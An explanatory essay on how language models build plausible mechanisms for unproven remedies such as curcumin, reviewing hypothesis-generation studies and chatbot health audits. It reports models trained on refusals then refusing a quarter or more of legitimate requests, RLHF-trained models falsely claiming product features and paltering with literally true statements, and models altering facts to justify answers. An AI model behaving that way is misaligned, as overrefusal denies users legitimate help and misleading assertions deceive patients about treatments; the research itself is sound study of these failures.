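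Chen and colleagues also trained two of the smaller models on 300 examples of good refusals, then tested them on cancer drugs not in the examples. GPT-4o-mini went from refusing 12 of 100 illogical requests to refusing all 100, and gave the right reason in 79. The smaller Llama model went from 30 refusals to 99. Scores on general and medical knowledge tests hardly changed. However, of 20 legitimate requests, the retrained GPT-4o-mini fulfilled only 15 and the retrained Llama only 12. The researchers regard this as a successful balance because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests is a small sample, but refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests would be a serious fault in a product.

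The same trade-off appears with newer models and more realistic questions. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues first had three cancer physicians review models' answers to questions drawn from real patients. The answers were generally accurate but often failed to address false presuppositions in the questions. The researchers then built a set of 585 cancer questions containing false presuppositions, choosing questions that models found difficult. No model corrected more than 43% of them, including the 2025 models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Because the set is deliberately hard, this figure does not estimate how models handle patients' ordinary questions.

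Adding an automatically tuned instruction to watch for false assumptions raised the figure to 80%. It also led models to find false assumptions in 41% of 150 questions that physicians had confirmed contained none, and lowered performance on other medical tests by a tenth. Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how common false assumptions are. If 100 of every 1,000 patients' questions contained one, and the same two rates held, the model would correctly object to 80 of the 100 and wrongly object to 369 of the other 900. Fewer than one in five of its objections would be justified. Half would be justified only if about a third of all questions contained a false assumption.

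This fix works by finding a mistake in the question, so even a perfect version would not help with speculative questions such as "Suppose this herb protects memory; how would it do so?", which give the model nothing to refuse or correct. A worried reader who asks this needs an extra sentence in the answer saying whether anyone has tested the herb in people and what happened. Adding that sentence unnecessarily also does less harm than objecting wrongly, because a pharmacologist who already knows the trials loses only a few seconds reading it and still gets the mechanism.

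## How a model builds a mechanism from a remedy and a disease

A model can write such a mechanism from just the name of a remedy and the name of a disease, even if nobody has studied the two together.

### Why two names are enough

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the words so far and the patterns in its training text. The medical part of that text contains huge numbers of sentences that link compounds to processes in the body, or those processes to diseases. A few processes, such as inflammation and oxidative stress (damage by reactive molecules), appear constantly in both kinds of sentence. Researchers have reported that many plant compounds reduce inflammation or oxidative stress, and they have implicated both in dementia, cancer, heart disease, diabetes and arthritis. When someone asks how a plant compound might treat one of these diseases, the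 model can link the compound to inflammation and inflammation to the disease, because its training text contains many examples of each link.

Suppose, as an illustration with made-up numbers, that there are 20 broad processes of this kind, and the literature links a well-studied compound to eight of them at random and a disease to eight of them at random. The two lists would share at least one process about 99.6% of the time, and about three on average. If each list had only three processes, they would share at least one about 40% of the time. Real links aren't random, but it is still true that the more researchers publish about a compound, the easier it is to connect it to any disease, whether or not it helps. For curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric, *A Review of Recent Curcumin Analogues* reports just over 300 distinct biological activities in the literature.

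The training text also includes failed trials, but usually not next to the mechanism. A medical paper explains in its introduction why a treatment might work and reports the results later, so even a paper about a failed trial contains a well-written case for the treatment. A question that begins "How might" probably leads a model towards text like these introductions. Missing links in a mechanism are even harder for a model to reproduce than failed trials, because often nobody has written about them. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways models mislead, lists skipped steps, unstated assumptions and unmarked weak points as forms of omission.

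Several incompatible mechanisms can also fit the same facts. *Position* (2026) argues that this is an old problem in science, and that language models make it worse by repeatedly turning an open question into a single fluent story.

An experiment in *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) shows how much a model's explanations depend on names. A language model used the column names in a dataset on cell-free protein production to suggest corrections to a simple statistical model, with a biochemical reason for each. When the researchers moved the names to the wrong columns, the language model wrote reasons that fit the wrong names. Two human raters, who did not know which version they were reading, marked 80 of 100 such corrections as inconsistent with the true columns. The predictions accounted for 65% of the variation with the right names, 57% with no names and 49% with the wrong ones. The names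 therefore helped the language model use real knowledge, but it kept applying that knowledge when the names no longer matched the data.

Models are more likely to report that they have found no pattern if the prompt mentions that there may be none. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) describes a test in which five models had to explain the pattern in series of numbers, some of them random. On average, the models called a random series random 12.8% of the time, but 75.8% of the time when the prompt mentioned that a series might be random. One model, o3, later accepted only 52 of its own 100 answers about random series as valid. Number series are very different from biology, but a user who asks "How might this herb help memory?" is also asking for an explanation without offering "It probably doesn't" as a possible answer.

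### Hypotheses with and without the biology in between

*HypoKG* (Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar, 2026) compared what models write when given only an enzyme and a rare disease with what they write when also shown the steps that connect the two. The researchers merged three databases of human biochemistry (KEGG, Rhea and UniProt) into a knowledge graph, a network whose links record facts such as which enzyme belongs to which pathway. The graph has 17,449 nodes and 31,709 links, and the researchers chose 550 paths through it, each leading from an enzyme to a rare disease. For 520 of the 550 pairs, they found no paper in PubMed, the main index of medical research, that mentioned both the enzyme and the disease.

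Six models wrote one hypothesis per path under each of four conditions, for a total of 13,200. Four were general models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B) and two were medical models (BioMistral and MedGemma). One condition gave the model only the enzyme. Two gave it the full path, with instructions either to compress the path into one focused claim or to interpret its strong and weak steps first. The last gave it only the enzyme and the disease, which is roughly what a chatbot gets from a question about a herb and memory loss.

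Other language models then scored each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on five criteria, which the researchers had developed with eight experts in biochemistry and metabolic disease. The averages were as follows.

| What the model saw | Relevance | Specific mechanism | Testability | Novelty | Evidence proportionality | Total (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme only | 1.01 | 3.09 | 4.04 | 2.74 | 1.55 | 12.43 |
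| Full path, to compress | 2.91 | 3.18 | 3.47 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 15.14 |
| Full path, to interpret | 2.90 | 3.16 | 3.42 | 2.70 | 2.78 | 14.96 |
| Enzyme and disease only | 3.37 | 3.23 | 3.92 | 3.58 | 2.58 | 16.68 |

The hypotheses generated from endpoints alone had the highest total score. They scored higher than both full-path versions on every criterion except evidence proportionality, which is how well the strength of a claim matches the evidence for it. A reader who valued specific, novel and testable ideas would have preferred the less supported hypotheses.

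One of the paper's worked examples concerns primary hyperoxaluria type 1, a rare inherited disease in which a faulty enzyme, AGXT, causes the body to make too much oxalate. The path in the graph runs from another enzyme, CDO1, to AGXT through a pathway they share. The endpoint-only hypothesis was that a lack of CDO1 makes the amino acid cysteine build up, and that the body then turns the surplus into the substance it uses to make oxalate. The hypothesis included an experiment to test this and scored 15 out of 25, but it scored only 2 for evidence proportionality because it presented an unsupported link as though it were known.

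When given only an enzyme, the models most often wrote about fatty liver disease, Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes, and almost never about the rare disease at the end of the path. This is consistent with the models following the connections that are written about most.

The totals are hard to interpret because the instructions differed between conditions. The endpoint-only prompt had an instruction to connect the enzyme to the named disease. The full-path prompts included a warning that some links were weak, and one also had an instruction not to feel pressure to reach the disease. The full-path wording could have lowered the relevance scores and raised the proportionality scores even if the path itself had no effect.

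Okonkwo and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by keeping the full-path prompts and the endpoints fixed while shuffling the steps in between. Evidence proportionality fell by 0.793 (from 2.805 to 2.012) when models had to compress the path, and by 0.592 when they had to interpret it. Novelty barely changed (2.788 before and 2.776 after), so ideas from scrambled paths looked as original as those from real ones. The fall in proportionality was large for most models, but BioMistral's score hardly changed in the interpretation task, which suggests that its answers had not depended on the order of the steps. Some of the fall may come from the scoring, since the criterion rewards intelligent use of the path, and a scrambled path offers little opportunity for that.

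Relying on model judges is a bigger weakness. Two judges scored every hypothesis, and their scores agreed least on evidence proportionality (a correlation of 0.668, compared with 0.776 for the total score). The judges also knew what each writer had seen, and their instructions capped the score of any hypothesis that invented a bridge without admitting uncertainty. They scored the full-path hypotheses only about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale, and for Llama they rated the endpoint-only hypotheses more proportionate.

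Human experts saw a much wider gap. Three biochemistry specialists rated the hypotheses for 55 of the paths without being told which condition each came from. For evidence proportionality, they gave the full-path versions 3.48 and 3.18 and the endpoint-only versions 2.11. For 50 of the 55 paths, all three said the endpoint-only hypothesis made speculative leaps. These experts were collaborators on the project, and the format of some answers may have revealed the condition, but their ratings are better evidence than the model judges' ratings.

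Nobody checked whether any of the hypotheses were true. Every enzyme in the test also had some recorded connection to its disease, so HypoKG doesn't show how readily a model will link two unrelated things.

### What training on human approval adds

After training a model on text, developers usually adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's replies, and the training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. People may well prefer an encouraging answer over "I don't know".

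*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), named for the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to truth, tested this in a simulated shop. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way. There were 1,200 scenarios for each situation. When the assistant had no information, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When the information showed that the feature was missing, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

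An untested herb is loosely like the product with the blank entry. Unlike the shop assistant, though, a chatbot asked about a herb usually has plenty of true biology to offer.

The researchers also checked whether the training had confused the models about the facts. They asked the models directly, in multiple-choice form, how probable each statement was, and compared the answers with what the models told customers. Their index of indifference to truth is

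BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability a model gives a statement and whether it asserts that statement to the customer. The index is 0 if the assertions follow the probabilities perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The researchers concluded that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, more than they had become confused about it.

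The result most relevant to mechanisms is about *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. The paper's example is a description of an investment fund's strong past returns that leaves out its high risks. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8% after RLHF, more than the three other kinds of misleading language the researchers measured. The estimated amount by which it reduced the value of a customer's purchase rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale. For unsupported claims, the reduction stayed about the same, at 0.58 before and 0.53 after. An accurate account of how a herb acts on an enzyme could mislead in the same way if it omits the failed trials.

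These were small models, trained to please a customer immediately, whereas commercial developers also train for accuracy. On a wider set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering rose by only 7.9%. The labels are also uncertain, because a model assigned them and people who tried the same task agreed with each other only slightly better than chance. The jump in false claims about the blank entry is firmer evidence, because it is much easier to judge whether a reply says that a phone has 5G than whether it palters.

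### A rationale for curcumin, sentence by sentence

The following rationale is made up, but it closely follows the case for curcumin in *The Role of Dietary Antioxidants and Their Potential Mechanisms in Alzheimer’s Disease* and in the introduction to *Oral curcumin for Alzheimer's disease*, a 2012 trial by Ringman, Frautschy and colleagues.

> Curcumin is an antioxidant and reduces inflammation, and both oxidative stress and inflammation play a part in Alzheimer's disease. It binds to amyloid-beta, the protein that forms plaques in the brain, and stops it from clumping. It enters the brain and reduces plaques. In clinical studies it has lowered markers of the disease. It may therefore protect memory.

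**"Curcumin is an antioxidant and reduces inflammation…"** This is true in a laboratory dish. According to *Mechanism-Guided Combination Pharmacology of Curcumin and Methotrexate*, such effects typically need 5 to 50 micromoles per litre, while blood levels after a 3.6-gram dose of plain curcumin rarely exceed 0.011 micromoles per litre. The laboratory concentrations are about 450 to 4,500 times as high. Even at 12 grams a day, the highest dose people tolerated, the blood level is about 36 times lower than the lowest of these laboratory concentrations.

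Supplement makers say that newer formulations solve this. Kroon, Berbee and colleagues (2023), in *Non-therapeutic plasma levels in individuals utilizing curcumin supplements in daily life*, tested 47 people who brought their own products, 34 formulations in all. Ninety minutes after a dose, the researchers could detect free curcumin in only two people, at about 1 nanogram per millilitre. When they added an enzyme that strips off the chemical groups the body attaches to curcumin, they could detect it in 42. Some manufacturers measure absorption this way, which also counts the inactive form. Defenders of the method reply that tissues might convert that form back, but *A pharmacokinetic study and critical reappraisal of curcumin formulations enhancing bioavailability* notes that one of the studies behind this idea used 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and questions whether the effect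 matters in patients.

Some of the laboratory results may not be real. Curcumin glows, binds metals and proteins, disrupts membranes and breaks down, and any of these can produce a positive test result when curcumin has not affected the intended target. Nelson, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Curcumin*, called it "an unstable, reactive, nonbioavailable compound". This is a problem for any system that learns from the literature, because papers report false positives in the same way as real discoveries. *Computational Literature-based Discovery for Natural Products Research* raises the same objection to the links that older software found by searching papers about curcumin.

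**"It binds to amyloid-beta… and stops it clumping."** Many laboratory studies report the binding, but their findings on clumping conflict. *Translational Feasibility of Curcumin for Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease* (Virk, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which curcumin prevented small clumps but sped up the formation of long fibres, and another in which it prevented both and broke up existing fibres. Supporters can explain either result as a benefit by saying that curcumin locks a toxic protein into a safer form when the fibres grow, or clears the fibres when they dissolve.

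**"It enters the brain and reduces plaques."** Curcumin does this in mice genetically altered to develop plaques. In some of the rodent experiments, researchers injected it into the abdomen, which avoids part of the problem with swallowing it. People also break curcumin down about 3.5 times as fast as rats do. Ringman and colleagues found no free curcumin in the spinal fluid of their patients, who took 2 or 4 grams a day. Virk and colleagues know of no clinical evidence that swallowed curcumin reaches that fluid at a useful concentration.

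**"In clinical studies it has lowered markers of the disease."** Two small studies reported lower levels of amyloid-beta and tau, the other protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. One of them gave curcumin to healthy middle-aged adults for four weeks and left out important statistics, and nobody has independently repeated the other. Ringman and colleagues found no change in either protein or in a standard marker of oxidative damage. In a fourth trial, amyloid-beta in the blood went up, which could mean that the brain was clearing it or that there was more of it. These markers are all surrogate outcomes, and even antibodies that remove amyloid from the brain delay the decline in thinking by only months.

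**"It may therefore protect memory."** Ringman and colleagues randomly assigned 36 people with Alzheimer's disease to curcumin or placebo for 24 weeks and found no benefit. On a 30-point test of thinking and memory, scores fell by 0.45 points on placebo, 1.89 on the lower dose and 2.90 on the higher dose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Review of Supplements That Patients Commonly Report Using for Dementia* describes a six-month trial in 34 patients that also found no difference, but the placebo group didn't decline, so there was no decline for curcumin to prevent. Memory did improve on curcumin in an 18-month trial of 40 older people without dementia, and a 2023 trial reported a benefit in 48 people with dementia.

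These trials, including the positive ones, are too small to show whether there is a modest benefit. Virk and colleagues conclude that no formulation has shown consistent efficacy against Alzheimer's disease. The word "may" in the rationale is therefore defensible, and published studies support most of the other statements. But a reader would not learn from the rationale that the blood levels are tiny, that the plaques were in mice, or that the trials in patients mostly found no benefit. The rationale also leaves out harm, including the rare liver injuries covered in *Rarely reported cases of hepatotoxicity associated with turmeric- and curcuminoid-containing dietary supplements*.

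### How much the rationale should change a reader's mind

A mechanism is weak evidence that a remedy works if its source supplies mechanisms almost as readily for useless remedies as for effective ones, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed. The table applies the same rule to two imaginary sources, starting from a 5% chance that a remedy works. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | Unselective source | Selective source |
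|---|---|---|
| Supplies a rationale if the remedy works | 99% | 90% |
| Supplies a rationale if it is useless | 95% | 30% |
| Rationales for 1,000 remedies, of which 50 work | 952 | 330 |
| Chance that a remedy with a rationale works | 5.2% | 13.6% |
| Chance that a remedy without one works | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The unselective source raises the chance that a remedy works from 5% to 5.2%, which is too small an increase for any patient to act on. The selective source raises it to 13.6%, which is still a poor reason to take a remedy but would greatly help a researcher, who could test 330 remedies instead of 1,000 and miss only five of the 50 that work.

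Nobody seems to have measured how often models supply a rationale for remedies that work and for remedies that don't, but there are figures for related tasks. In *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to reason from known biology about whether a drug would change the activity of a particular gene in melanoma cells. The correct answer was yes for 29.0% of the drug-gene pairs. With one standard prompt, a model answered yes for 92.1% of the pairs it answered. Even if it correctly answered yes for every pair where the drug had an effect, it must also have answered yes for about 89% of the pairs where the drug had none, assuming the pairs it skipped were typical. A yes from that model could raise a 5% chance that a drug affects a gene to 5.6% at most. This was an extreme case, but models also answered yes for most pairs in several other runs. When the researchers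 held the gene fixed, the models were close to chance at identifying which drugs affected it.

Models can be selective, however. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, gave five models lists of genes and asked what function the genes shared. GPT-4 gave a confident or fairly confident answer for 98% of real sets and declined to name a function for 87% of random ones. If a model were that selective about remedies, its rationale would raise a 5% chance that a remedy works to about 28%. The prompt gave the models a fixed phrase to use when they saw no common function, but Gemini Pro and Mixtral were still falsely confident about random sets. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025) also found that most models handled questions about randomly chosen, irrelevant proteins better than questions about real links.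 But a random protein is easier to reject than an unproven supplement, which usually has some real biological connection to the disease, as curcumin does.

Researchers could measure a model's selectivity directly by collecting remedies that good trials have shown to work or not to work, asking the model for a mechanism for each, and counting how often it supplies one. The prompt would have to let the model decline. The trials should also be newer than the model's training text. Otherwise the model might decline because it had learned the result, and the test would not measure its judgement of mechanisms.

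An easier test is to ask a model for opposite effects, such as how curcumin would protect memory and how it would damage it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) uses prompts of this kind, telling the model to argue for an answer "no matter what" in one prompt and against it in the other. There is reason to expect models to comply. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes gave the same answer to a question and its reverse, and often altered the facts to justify it.

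The reverse case for curcumin is easy to write without altering any facts. The laboratory studies that Virk and colleagues review include reports that curcumin speeds up the growth of amyloid fibres, that high concentrations slow the multiplication of cells that form new neurons, that high doses activate the brain's inflammatory support cells, and that its complexes with metals can damage DNA. A model could use these reports to argue that curcumin may hasten memory loss. That argument would have the same kind of support as the first rationale and the same gaps, including its reliance on concentrations that a person taking capsules would never reach.

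A compound can have opposite effects at different doses, so the test should cover the overall effect of a stated dose in people. Pharmacologists who didn't know the trial results could then read the account of benefit and the account of harm and pick the more convincing one. If their choices matched the trial results only about half the time, the accounts would carry no information about whether the remedy helps or harms.

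## What chatbots tell people about supplements, diets and remedies

Researchers usually study chatbots' health answers through audits, in which they put a fixed list of questions to one or more chatbots and ask experts to grade the replies. Several audits have covered supplements, diets and unproven treatments, and most of the headline figures are bad. The figures are hard to compare because a grade such as "wrong" or "problematic" can cover quite different faults.

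Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether black vinegar, a popular supplement in Japan, helps against cancer. The chatbot could state a false fact, such as describing a trial that never took place. It could overstate the benefit by calling vinegar an effective treatment. It could cite a bad source, such as a shop that sells vinegar, even if the cited claim is true. Or it could correctly explain that vinegar contains antioxidants, which neutralise molecules that damage cells, without mentioning whether anyone has tried vinegar on people with cancer. This last reply is a *bare mechanism*, a true account of the biology without evidence about patient outcomes.

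Because a bare mechanism contains no false statement to mark, an audit will count it only if its designers planned to look for it.

### The *BMJ Open* audit

*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, is the best-known audit. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and six colleagues asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject graded the 250 replies as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. According to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a problematic reply was one that could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if the reader followed it without professional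 guidance.

The experts graded 124 replies (49.6%) as problematic, including 49 (19.6% of all replies) that they graded as highly problematic. The results depended heavily on whether the question was closed or open-ended. Closed questions usually had one correct answer that matched the scientific consensus, while open-ended questions usually called for a list. The counts below come from the published totals, and some were calculated by subtraction.

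| Grade | Open-ended questions | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-problematic | 51 | 75 |
| Somewhat problematic | 34 | 41 |
| Highly problematic | 40 (32%) | 9 (7.2%) |
| Total | 125 | 125 |

Mild problems were about equally common with open and closed questions, but serious problems were more than four times as common with open ones. Jeukendrup, who co-wrote the audit, suggests in *When AI gets health questions wrong* that more freedom gives a model more room to speculate and offer unsupported advice. Another possible explanation is that a list of ten supplements gives a chatbot ten chances to recommend a bad one. Some open questions also contain a false assumption. Eickhoff (2026), in *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, gives the example of a patient who asks which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer. A list of clinics would leave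 that assumption uncorrected.

Tiller and colleagues scored chatbot replies on each topic, using a scale where zero is roughly what chance would produce and higher values are worse. Nutrition scored +4.35, athletic performance +3.74, stem cells +1.25, cancer −2.12 and vaccines −2.57. Even for cancer and vaccines, about a quarter of the replies were problematic. Eickhoff attributes the gap to vaccines and cancer having large, well-organised bodies of research, while online advice about nutrition and sport is full of contradictions. That is plausible, but each topic's score rests on only ten questions, and the nutrition questions may have been harder.

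News coverage singled out Grok, with 58% of its replies graded problematic, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. The overall difference between chatbots could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.566). BMJ Group's press release gives 58% as the share of Grok's replies that were *highly* problematic. That can't be right, because Grok would then have produced 29 of the 49 such replies in the whole audit, far more than the slight excess that Tiller and colleagues report.

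The only two refusals came from Meta AI, in response to questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. Jeukendrup thinks a refusal would sometimes have been safer. That is probably true for questions about steroid doses, but a person who asks whether a supplement works learns nothing from a refusal. A reply that no good trial has shown a benefit is just as cautious and much more useful.

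The researchers also asked each chatbot for ten scientific references in each subject, 25 lists in all. No list was fully accurate, and the median score for completeness was 40%. The errors included wrong authors, broken links, and papers that do not exist.

The 50% figure doesn't estimate how often chatbots mislead their users. Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions to resemble common searches and popular myths, but also to push the chatbots towards bad advice, and they accept that this may have overstated the problem. Eickhoff replies that most people's health questions aren't carefully worded either, and Jeukendrup points out that fear, headlines and prior beliefs shape what people ask. Both are right about users, but 50 deliberately difficult questions still aren't a fair sample of what users ask. Estimating a typical error rate would require questions drawn at random from real conversations.

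### Thirty supplements and six diseases

Two audits from the University of Tokyo used much plainer questions. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft Copilot, which searches the web before it replies. *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two models behind ChatGPT.

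The researchers chose the 30 best-selling supplements in Japan, including garlic, turmeric, royal jelly and softshell turtle. They asked in Japanese whether each was effective against cancer, diabetes, obesity, constipation, joint pain and high blood pressure, for a total of 180 questions. They questioned Copilot and GPT-4 between July and September 2023, and GPT-4o in September 2024. They tested all three settings Copilot had at the time (creative, balanced and precise).

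Two physicians classed each of the 180 uses as effective, uncertain or ineffective, based on the research summaries that Japan's National Institute of Health and Nutrition publishes for each supplement. These summaries cover research ranging from animal experiments to randomised trials. The physicians then sorted the chatbots' replies into the same three groups and counted a reply as correct if its label matched the one they had given that use.

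| System | "Effective" | "Uncertain" | "Not effective" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, creative | 53 | 85 | 42 | 65 (36%) |
| Copilot, balanced | 86 | 54 | 40 | 57 (32%) |
| Copilot, precise | 81 | 55 | 44 | 57 (32%) |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 76 | 84 | 100 (56%) |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 68 | 94 | 106 (59%) |

The physicians judged only three of the 180 uses effective: turmeric and hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for high blood pressure. Copilot called a supplement effective in 220 of its 540 replies. At most nine of those replies could be correct, one for each of the three uses in each of the three settings, so at least 211 overstated the benefit by the physicians' standard.

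ChatGPT's errors, by contrast, were mostly cases where it called a use uncertain and the physicians had classed it as ineffective. These made up 46 of GPT-4o's 74 incorrect replies and 45 of GPT-4's 80. Whether they are errors depends on what "ineffective" means. Under GRADE, a supplement's effect is unknown if nobody has run a good trial of it, and "uncertain" is then the better answer. Counting these replies as acceptable would raise GPT-4o's score from 59% to 84% and GPT-4's from 56% to 81%.

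The physicians' standard also made it easy to score well by always answering "not effective". GPT-4o gave 106 correct replies. At most 22 of these were "uncertain" (68 minus the 46 errors), and at most three were "effective", if the physicians used the same classification in both audits. That leaves at least 81 correct replies of "not effective". Adding the 46 ineffective uses that GPT-4o called uncertain gives at least 127 ineffective uses out of 180. A program that always answered "not effective" would therefore have scored at least 70%, well ahead of either ChatGPT model, while being wrong about all three supplements that the physicians thought worked. So ChatGPT's accuracy figures are a poor measure of how well it understood the evidence. The result for Copilot is more robust, because its mistaken endorsements would still be wrong if the line between "uncertain" and "ineffective" were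 moved.

Copilot ran on GPT-4, and the researchers asked both systems the same questions in the same months, but Copilot endorsed 41% of the uses and GPT-4 endorsed 11%. Microsoft's instructions and settings may explain part of the gap, but the obvious difference is that Copilot retrieved web pages about supplements before answering. In the experiments on wording, its searches seemed to keep its answers consistent when users pushed a false claim, which helps only if the pages are reliable.

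Liu and colleagues followed all 3,081 links in Copilot's replies and classed 72.7% of the sources as unverified. Blogs, personal articles and other unregulated health sites made up 61.4% of all links, while government websites made up 1.5%. The researchers' definition of "verified" was generous and included Wikipedia and the websites of food and drug manufacturers. If manufacturers' sites are counted as doubtful because the companies are interested parties, the share of doubtful sources rises to about 81%. About one reply in ten included at least one link to a page that did not support the claim attached to it.

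Copilot's replies generally opened with a verdict, then described the supplement's ingredients and what they might do in the body, and ended with a summary. Positive verdicts were often blunt, along the lines of "Yes, this is effective," while negative ones were softer and often added that the supplement might still help indirectly. The summary tended to weaken the opening verdict, for instance by noting that effects vary between people, so someone who read only the first line would often have come away more convinced than someone who read to the end.

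Only 48.5% of Copilot's replies recommended seeing a health professional, compared with 93% of ChatGPT's. Of the 24 ChatGPT replies without this advice, 22 were about obesity or constipation. Copilot was also least accurate on constipation (19%) and most accurate on cancer (49%). The researchers suggest that companies in Japan rarely sell supplements as cancer treatments, so the web contains less misinformation on the subject. An earlier study of newspaper advertisements there found none for such supplements. ChatGPT's accuracy varied less between diseases, and the differences could be due to chance.

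### Where the links lead

Sellers' claims can also get into a chatbot's answers through the pages it cites. Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, led a study of this at Simon Fraser University in Canada. The researchers sent six chatbots 540 queries from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto. They asked, for example, whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease or help with autism or cerebral palsy. Clinics in many countries sell unproven stem cell treatments for these conditions.

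Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that the chatbots' replies contained 5,025 links. Of these, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments to consumers, 49.1% to research institutions, and 3.7% to government and other public bodies. The share of links to sellers was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok.

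Grok, which had the highest share of problematic replies in the *BMJ Open* audit, almost never linked to a seller. The two results don't conflict, because the versions and questions were different, but they show the danger of ranking chatbots by a single fault. Counting links also ignores the text around them, so a reply that named a clinic as an example of an unproven offer would count the same as a recommendation.

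Some of the clinics did not sell stem cells. Of the links to for-profit providers, 17.3% led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that the questions had not mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. If so, a business can appear in a chatbot's answer about a treatment it does not offer by publishing a web page about that treatment.

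Developers could respond by limiting a chatbot to approved sources. The White House launched such a chatbot, America.gov, on September 29, 2026, promising answers only from official government sources. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician and CBS News correspondent Céline Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong.

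One journalist's 37 questions are a much smaller test than the audits, and they were not mainly about supplements. Legum also reports that the chatbot was censored within hours of its launch, so users may no longer get the answers Gounder got. A chatbot limited to approved sources will not link to a clinic's sales page, but its answers depend on whoever controls those sources. America.gov's health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. On the day of the launch, he told a summit that AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country.

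### Why bare mechanisms go uncounted

Liu and colleagues in Tokyo came closest to counting mechanisms. They found that all 360 of ChatGPT's replies began with a general statement and then listed effects, mechanisms and cautions. They had asked only whether each supplement was effective, but ChatGPT included mechanisms even for the many uses it judged ineffective.

The reply about garlic and obesity is typical. The chatbot wrote that compounds in garlic may speed up metabolism, that the strong flavour may reduce appetite, and that some studies suggest garlic prevents fat from building up. It did not say whether those studies were in mice or people, or whether anyone had lost weight. It ended with sensible advice about diet, exercise and seeing a nutritionist or physician. A reply like this would probably be classed as "uncertain", and it would then count as correct if the physicians had also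 classed garlic as uncertain for obesity. Auditors who check only the verdict can therefore mark a reply correct even if it describes a mechanism without giving evidence that the remedy works.

ChatGPT's reply about black vinegar and cancer was a little better. It included the caveat that nobody can definitively claim a direct effect on cancer, but added that vinegar may lower the risk by neutralising free radicals. Researchers gave beta-carotene to Finnish smokers on the same reasoning, and the smokers who took it developed more lung cancer. ChatGPT's reply about blueberries described their antioxidants in the same way, but also stated that there is no scientific evidence that eating them can cure cancer. The biology in the two replies is nearly identical, but only the blueberry reply comes close to reporting trial results, and its statement about evidence covers curing cancer, while most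 of the reply is about preventing it.

Liu and colleagues counted vague wording and found phrases such as "may help" in 82.5% of the replies. In the *BMJ Open* audit, the chatbots answered with confidence and few caveats, but eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* quotes its researchers as also criticising "hedging language that provided false balance between scientific and non-scientific information". The two complaints are compatible, because a phrase like "garlic may help" sounds cautious but could be said equally of a remedy that nobody has tested and one that has failed in three trials.

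The table shows which faults each design could pick up.

| Audit | False fact | Overstated benefit | Bare mechanism | Bad source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ Open*, five chatbots | Yes | Yes | Possibly, but not counted separately | Yes, in the reference lists |
| Tokyo, Copilot | Partly, by checking claims against links | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tokyo, ChatGPT | In examples only | Yes | Mechanisms noted, missing trials not counted | No |
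| Simon Fraser, stem cells | No | No | No | Yes |

In the *BMJ Open* audit, experts scored replies for completeness as well as accuracy, so an expert who knew the relevant trials could mark down a reply that explained a mechanism without mentioning them. But the final grade combines that omission with invented facts, false balance and dangerous advice, so the results don't show how many of the 124 problematic replies described the biology accurately but left out the trials.

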